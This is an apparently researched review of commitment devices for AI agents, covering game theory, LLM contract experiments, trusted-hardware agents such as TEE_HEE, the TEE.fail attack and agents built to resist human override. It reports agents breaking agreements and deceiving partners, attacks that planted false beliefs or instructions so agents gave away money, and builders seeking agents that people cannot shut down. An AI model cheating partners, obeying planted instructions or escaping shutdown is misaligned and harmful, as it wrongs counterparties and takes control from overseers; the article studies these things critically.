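A mediator draws a random signal that both drivers see. With probability 2/3 it tells one driver to go fast and the other to stop, and with probability 1/3 it tells one to proceed with caution and the other to stop. Each driver is equally likely to get either role. If both obey, each expects

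$$\tfrac13(7) + \tfrac13(2) + \tfrac16(6) + \tfrac16(2) = 4.33.$$

A driver who decides in advance to ignore the signal does worse, averaging 4 by always going fast, 3.68 by always using caution and 3 by always stopping. Obeying is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by committing to a single action before seeing the signal. Common learning algorithms reach this kind of equilibrium quickly, so it is popular in research on multi-agent learning.

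But once the drivers have seen the signal, they may want to disobey it. A driver told to use caution while the other stops gets 6 by obeying, but would get 7 by going fast. The driver told to stop also has a reason to disobey, although the paper doesn't mention it, because they would get 3 instead of 2 by going fast against a cautious driver. If both disobey, they crash and get 0. The equilibrium relies on a commitment to obey that the game doesn't provide.

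A deposit of more than 1, which a driver loses by disobeying, would remove both temptations, but it wouldn't stop a driver from bribing the mediator. If the mediator always tells that driver to go fast and the other to stop, the briber gets 7 every time instead of an average of 4.33, and both drivers still obey the signal. Sun and colleagues estimate that the mediator could earn about 2 per draw this way. A single rigged draw is impossible to spot, because an honest mediator would send the same signal a third of the time. But an honest mediator would send it ten times in a row only one time in 59,049, so a mediator who always cheats would soon look suspicious.

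Letting the two cars read each other's programs isn't enough either. A car that misreads "caution" as "fast" does better than one that reads the signal correctly, and its owner might make it misread the signal on purpose.

### FRP-38: contracts for language models

Sun and colleagues ended by calling for experiments. Flashbots sponsored one as its research project FRP-38, and *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which Sun co-authored, gives the full results. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, but the main figures come from GPT-4 alone.

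The agents played three games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma in which two shops set prices. In the second, a public goods game, players invest in a shared fund that pays everyone equally, so each is tempted to let the others invest. In the third, the harvest game, four players collect apples on a grid for 20 rounds. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply.

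In each round, one randomly chosen agent could propose a contract and the others voted on it. The researchers fixed the type of contract, such as a payment for picking apples where few are left, and the proposer chose the amount. Agents could still break the contract, but the game's code then collected the payment automatically.

| Game | Total reward without contracts | Total reward with contracts | Reported gain |
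|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 60 | 200% |
| Public goods | 60 | 84 | 40% |
| Harvest | 10.32 | 13.72 | 33% |

The first row doesn't match the game in the paper's appendix. There, each shop earns $20 if both cooperate and $10 if both defect, and a shop that defects alone earns $30 while the other earns nothing. The total can't exceed $40, since a contract only moves money between the shops. With those payoffs, full cooperation would raise the total from $20 to $40, a gain of 100% over mutual defection.

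The appendix also casts doubt on how well GPT-4 understood the game. GPT-4 proposed a sensible penalty of $15 for defecting, but then reasoned that it should cooperate even if the other shop rejected the contract. Without a contract, defecting always earns $10 more. So some of the cooperation may have come from GPT-4's general willingness to cooperate rather than from the contract.

The harvest result is more informative. The apples lasted 18 rounds on average with contracts and 13 without. When only half the players could use contracts, those players did better than the rest, and the gain in the total fell to 15%. Agents did worse when they had more freedom to design contracts. According to Flashbots' summary, *FRP-38*, GPT-4 also proposed or accepted limits on picking even in areas with plenty of apples, then paid penalties for breaking them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 refused contracts more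 often. All these results come from ten runs of each of the first two games and five runs of each version of the third.

### Experiments with newer models

Most newer models lack GPT-4's tendency to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on four games in which individual and group interests conflict. When the models played once with no way to commit, nearly all defected. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

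The researchers then added mechanisms that could support cooperation. For contracts, each agent proposed a set of payments, the group voted, and the winning proposal took effect if everyone accepted it. For mediation, agents voted on a published plan and could let a mediator act for them. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average results were:

| Mechanism | Average payoff |
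|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In a simulation where users gradually switched to the models that earned most, contracts and mediation both rose to about 1.

These results support Sun's view that commitment is valuable to self-interested agents. But the experiment assumes an honest mediator and perfect enforcement, and the 2023 paper questions both assumptions. The gains were also uneven. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, though with a wide margin of error.

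The form of the contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, paying for each move with a chip of the matching colour. One agent held the red chips and the other the blue ones, so they could promise to pay for each other's moves. Without contracts, agents broke 32% of these promises on average. When code enforced the agreements, the joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

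Contracts in ordinary language did less well, although another AI model interpreted and enforced them. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with code contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. Agents with ordinary-language contracts often turned down further trades because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. In another version, agents negotiated over sharing their final points. On boards where only one agent could finish alone, 39% of these deals gave points to only one side.

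Without enforcement, agents often break their agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a catering contract and then decide, over several weeks of simulated business, whether to honour it. Agents cheated cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. Instructing them not to cheat, or adding institutional incentives to comply, lowered the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but also substantially reduced their earnings. Instructions can therefore partly replace a commitment device, but the other party has to trust whoever gives them.

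Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested a setup close to program equilibrium. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would always cooperate with a partner who always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time. Agents running Kimi K2 then wrote programs that could read each other's code, and revised them over ten matches of ten rounds each. The researchers told some agents to cooperate, some to deceive and some to maximise their payoff.

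The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match, and later versions relied more on how the opponent had behaved. In a simulated population where successful types spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, about collecting coins, the pure payoff-maximisers took over. Readable code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation. Because each match lasted ten rounds, agents could also cooperate by copying the opponent's last move, so the cooperation that occurred is weak evidence for program equilibrium.

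### Commitment in the wider literature

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, named commitment as one of the main abilities cooperative agents need. The 2023 paper adds the security question of who runs the commitment device and what they could gain by abusing it.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) focus more on practical use. They suggest that agents could use commitment devices to pay for shared projects, or to agree to avoid a risky activity as long as others do too. They expect smart contracts to be the most useful kind in the short term, because one agent can promise a payment in code that the other can check. But a smart contract can't respond to events in the outside world without a reliable digital source of information about them. Another option is to change an agent's parameters so that it keeps a promise, but its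 user can still shut it down.

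## AI agents that bind themselves with trusted hardware

A smart contract can hold a deposit and pay it out under fixed rules, but it can't keep a password or trade secret on most blockchains because they are public. A person who knows a password can promise never to use it again but can't prove they have forgotten it. Sun's later work uses TEEs for promises of this kind. If a program inside a TEE creates a password and never sends it out, no person ever learns it, and outsiders can use remote attestation to check which code controls its use.

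### TEE_HEE

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on the social network X, attracted a large following in 2024. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, could use the account too, so followers had to trust that the posts came from the chatbot. Nous Research presented TEE_HEE as a way to remove that doubt.

TEE_HEE posted on X every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether. Its passwords and the private key that controlled its money existed only inside an Intel TEE. The attestation contained a fingerprint of the software, details of the hardware's security updates and the name of the X account. The program produced the attestation only after taking sole control of the account, so an attestation naming the account was evidence that the developers could no longer log in.

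The attestation was much weaker evidence of who was writing the posts. TEE_HEE's memory and main program ran inside the TEE, but its language model did not. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, an outside service, and Nous Research acknowledged that it had to trust OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. A dishonest service could have written the posts itself without changing the attestation. This weakness is now easier to fix. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which Nvidia's Hopper chips lost no more than 7% of their performance when they ran models in a protected mode.

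The developers also gave up control only temporarily. After seven days the program released the credentials to an administrator, who could recover the account or give it to another AI. The team could also switch off the machine at any time, which would have stopped TEE_HEE from posting without letting anyone else post in its name. These limits weakened the commitment but let the developers intervene if the agent misbehaved.

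### A pill for forgetting

TEE_HEE kept a secret from its makers, while the agents that Schlegel and Sun study in *Conditional Recall* learn a secret and then forget it. A language model retains nothing from a conversation unless the software around it saves a copy, so forgetting is easy. A TEE can prove that the software saved nothing.

Their model uses an imaginary pill called X. Game theorists describe a player's knowledge with information sets, which are groups of situations that the player can't tell apart when choosing a move. Suppose Player 1 chooses A or B, and Player 2 sees the choice before moving. Player 2 then has two information sets, {A} and {B}. If Player 2 takes the pill, the two sets merge into {A, B}, and Player 2 has to choose the same move for both. Schlegel and Sun call this a coarsening of the information sets.

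The pill can merge information sets but never split them, so it can't give a player new knowledge, and it erases information permanently. It doesn't change the payoffs, and a player can use it only once. The player remembers taking it, and the other players see the player take it. As with Kim's box, this last condition is essential, because forgetting in secret wouldn't change what the others do.

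The first application is to a paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer won't pay for information without inspecting it, but once they have inspected it, they have no need to pay. Suppose a buyer must choose between two actions, one worth 10 and the other worth 0, and has no idea which is which. Guessing is worth 5 on average. A seller who knows the answer asks for 3. Without the pill, the buyer would look at the answer, refuse to pay and get 10, so the seller never shows it.

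With the pill, the buyer first deposits the 3 with a third party and then inspects the answer. The buyer can get the money back only after taking the pill. A buyer who refuses to buy goes back to guessing, which is worth 5, while buying is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the buyer pays. The seller can also take the pill, which prevents a second sale to somebody else. Schlegel and Sun tell this as a story about an American spy selling a list of agents to the KGB. A human buyer could copy the list before swallowing the pill, so the scheme needs a place where the buyer can inspect information but not carry it out, which a TEE is meant to provide.

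### The forgetful monopolist

Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a shop meets the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day and values it at $v$ both times. The shop knows only that $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

A shop with a memory charges 0.30 on the first day. If the customer buys, the shop infers that $v$ is high and charges 0.60 on the second day. Otherwise it charges 0.30 again. The customer anticipates this and buys on the first day only if $v$ is at least 0.60. At exactly 0.60, buying on the first day gives a surplus of 0.30 and then nothing, while waiting gives nothing and then 0.30. Customers above 0.60 make up 40% of the total and pay 0.90 over the two days. Those between 0.30 and 0.60 make up 30% and pay 0.30 once. The shop's expected revenue is therefore

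$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.45.$$

Schlegel and Sun swap the weights 0.4 and 0.3 in their printed sum, which would give 0.39, but their total of 0.45 is correct.

A shop that verifiably forgets its customers treats each day as the first, so it charges 0.50 both times. Half of all customers buy on both days, and the shop earns 0.50 in total. Schlegel and Sun calculate only the revenue, but the customer's surplus, $v$ minus the price summed over both days, is also easy to calculate.

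| | Shop remembers | Shop forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's revenue | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Customer's surplus | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.775 | 0.75 |

The shop gains 0.05 and the customer loses 0.075. Every customer who values the item at more than 0.30 is worse off. Forgetting lowers total welfare here, although Schlegel and Sun include this example among the games where it leads to more efficient results.

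In another example, a tourist haggles over a carpet. The vendor wants $10,000 and the tourist offers $4,000. Each waits for the other to give in, because each might be facing someone who never will. If the vendor sees the tourist take a pill that makes the tourist lose track of how long they have been haggling, the vendor knows that waiting won't wear the tourist down and accepts $4,000. This saves time, but if the vendor had a pill too, the two could end up with incompatible demands, like Kim and Don.

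Forgetting sometimes helps only when a whole group does it. In one example, a gang extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, so that the next owner will think it is reckless. One owner who takes a pill to forget gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. But if all the owners take the pill in front of the gang, a killing no longer builds its reputation, and a rational gang accepts small payments. This works only if the owners believe that a truly reckless gang is unlikely.

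### Selling an invention

Eight months before *Conditional Recall*, *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) showed how Arrow's paradox affects inventors. Sun is one of its five authors. Its title is a play on NDA, or non-disclosure agreement.

Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with an investor's help, but the inventor alone could make only $200,000 from it. An investor who sees the invention can use it without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and gets $200,000, and the investor gets nothing.

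In the NDAI scheme, each side sends an AI agent into a TEE, and the investor's agent has a budget. The inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes everything. The model assumes the agents divide the extra $800,000 equally, so the inventor receives $600,000 and the investor keeps $400,000. In general, an inventor who could make a fraction $\alpha$ of the value on their own receives $(1+\alpha)/2$ of it. The main theorem is that with secure hardware and agents that faithfully serve their owners, the only equilibrium is full disclosure followed by a sale, and both sides do better than before.

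Stephenson and colleagues also explain why they don't rely on cryptographic proofs that reveal single facts about an invention. A buyer might receive proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, pay for it expecting a forklift, and receive an elephant. An agent that can see the whole invention can work out what else to ask about it.

To allow for imperfect hardware, they divide the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that no fewer than $k$ of them can reconstruct it. If $k$ providers conspire to steal a secret worth $\omega$, somebody catches them with probability $p_k$, and each then loses $C$. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

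$$(1-p_k)\,\frac{\omega}{k} \le p_k\,C.$$

In their example, three of five providers must conspire, the chance of detection is 4.4%, and each provider has a business worth $7.5 billion to lose. The limit is then about $1 billion, and an inventor with a more valuable secret would reveal only part of it. They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc". The most doubtful one is that the thief is a provider, because somebody who buys a few servers and breaks into them has no such business to lose.

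The agents can also make mistakes. The investor's agent may offer too much or too little, but its budget limits any overpayment, and the inventor's agent rejects any underpayment. If the best possible invention is worth 1 and the inventor's share is 0.6, as above, the investor still profits on average despite errors of up to 0.6 in either direction. Without the budget limit, the investor would start losing money when errors reached 0.4. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the scheme preserves most of the gains from trade. But in their model, half the offers are too low and the inventor's agent rejects even the smallest shortfall, so half the deals fail however small the errors are. When errors are small, the investor could avoid this by telling its agent to offer slightly more.

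### How language models react to attestation

Bottazzi and Park took up the idea in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), where they thank Sun and Andrew Miller, another author of *NDAI*, for discussions. They first tried NDAI-style negotiations in the board game Diplomacy, expecting more alliances, but the AI players formed fewer and weaker ones.

Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models couldn't distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones, so they prompted ten of them to act for an inventor and answer a buyer's question. They varied the evidence that the conversation was private and used another model to score, from 0 to 1, how much each answer revealed.

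| What the model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It was in a TEE, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It was in a TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It was in a TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the attestation failed. When it passed, seven revealed more than they had on the bare claim, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went from 0.24 to 0.64. Three revealed less, and GPT-4o's score fell by 0.53.

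None of the models ran in a TEE, and the attestation was only a line of text saying the check had passed or failed. Anyone who controls a model's input could fake that line, so a model that ignored it wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The inventor could check the attestation before sending the agent in, and then instruct it to disclose everything. But many models also revealed more when privacy was claimed without proof, which a dishonest buyer could exploit.

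Work on the idea has continued at Flashbots, where Quintus Kilbourn gave a talk on NDAI at an event in July 2026. Sun was not listed as a speaker.

### Attacks on the hardware

All of these schemes fail if someone can read the TEE's memory. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a server's processor and memory. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, but the equipment is cheap, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attack works against current Intel and AMD processors, and SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

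Besides exposing secrets, the attack can recover the key that signs attestations, so a compromised machine can pass as a secure one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged Intel attestation that passed at the highest trust level. The researchers also demonstrated the attack on a test version of BuilderNet, Flashbots' block builder.

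AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for the attack because it never designed its TEEs to withstand physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. A full repair would require new memory-encryption hardware, which Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers unrealistic for now.

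The practical defence is to control who can touch the machine. Flashbots replied that it allows operators to run its systems only in vetted cloud environments. Sakurai proposes that organisations sign certificates for the processors they manage, so that customers can check whether a TEE is in a guarded data centre. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips. These measures should stop most outsiders, but customers have to trust the company that guards the building. They also conflict with Sun's ideal of a permissionless device, because a network that accepts anyone's hardware may accept an attacker's.

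Guards don't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract an attestation key from AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors using software alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a chipmaker working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake TEE, and nothing in the design would prevent it.

### Agents that people can't override

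Even perfect hardware would guarantee only that the expected program is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, warns that attestation doesn't show that the code is correct. This matters even more with a language model, because nobody can read its code and predict everything it will do. In one experiment with agents in TEEs, attackers flooded an agent's social-media feed with messages until it believed that it owned a token called Betty, even though the hardware was working as intended.

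Mistakes like this cost more when the agent has money. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025, since updated), Marino and Juels describe an agent that meant to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent sent an attacker about $100,000 after receiving planted instructions. Unlike many bank payments, blockchain payments generally can't be reversed.

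Marino and Juels argue that AI agents can do new kinds of harm with cryptocurrency. An agent told to increase its funds might set up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. It might be impossible to remove the contract or trace it to the agent, and the contract could keep taking victims' money after the agent is gone. The agent could also hire accomplices, who would trust the contract to pay them automatically. Marino and Juels concede that the barriers to stopping such schemes are not absolute, since exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency into cash, and some issuers can freeze their tokens.

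For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who build such agents and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. Several builders wanted agents beyond human control because they distrusted human managers more than software. If only the agent holds the keys, its creator can't sell off its tokens and disappear. An agent can also carry out a community's spending rules at any hour, and because its payments are public, members can check that it followed them.

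The same people worried about stopping an agent that goes wrong. An off switch gives somebody the control that the design was meant to remove. One developer said it was very hard to prove that an agent had shut down for good, which is much like proving that a password has been forgotten. Hu and colleagues find no settled legal answer on whether the original developer, the owners of the computers or the holders of the agent's tokens should be responsible for the damage. One developer accepted responsibility because the team could still keep the agent running or stop it.

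The interviews show what builders think, but not how often agents cause harm, and they leave out the people such agents might harm. Most current agents are easier to stop than their descriptions suggest. One participant said that they would collapse without outside data and model services. Davide Crapis, one of Sun's co-authors on the 2023 paper, co-created a proposed Ethereum standard for registering "trustless agents". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities never became active agents, and that 53% of those on Ethereum lacked even a link to the agent's details.

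Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, treat resistance to human control as a matter of degree that depends on how hard it is to interfere with the systems an agent runs on. TEE_HEE was relatively easy to interfere with because it ran on one machine and had a seven-day limit. An agent that could pay for its own computing on many independent machines would be much harder to stop.

Developers can also limit what an agent can do. Marino and Juels suggest spending limits and human approval for unusual payments. A TEE works well for spending limits. If ordinary code around the model refuses any payment above $100, attestation can show that the limit is in force, but not how the model will behave. The budget in the NDAI scheme works the same way.
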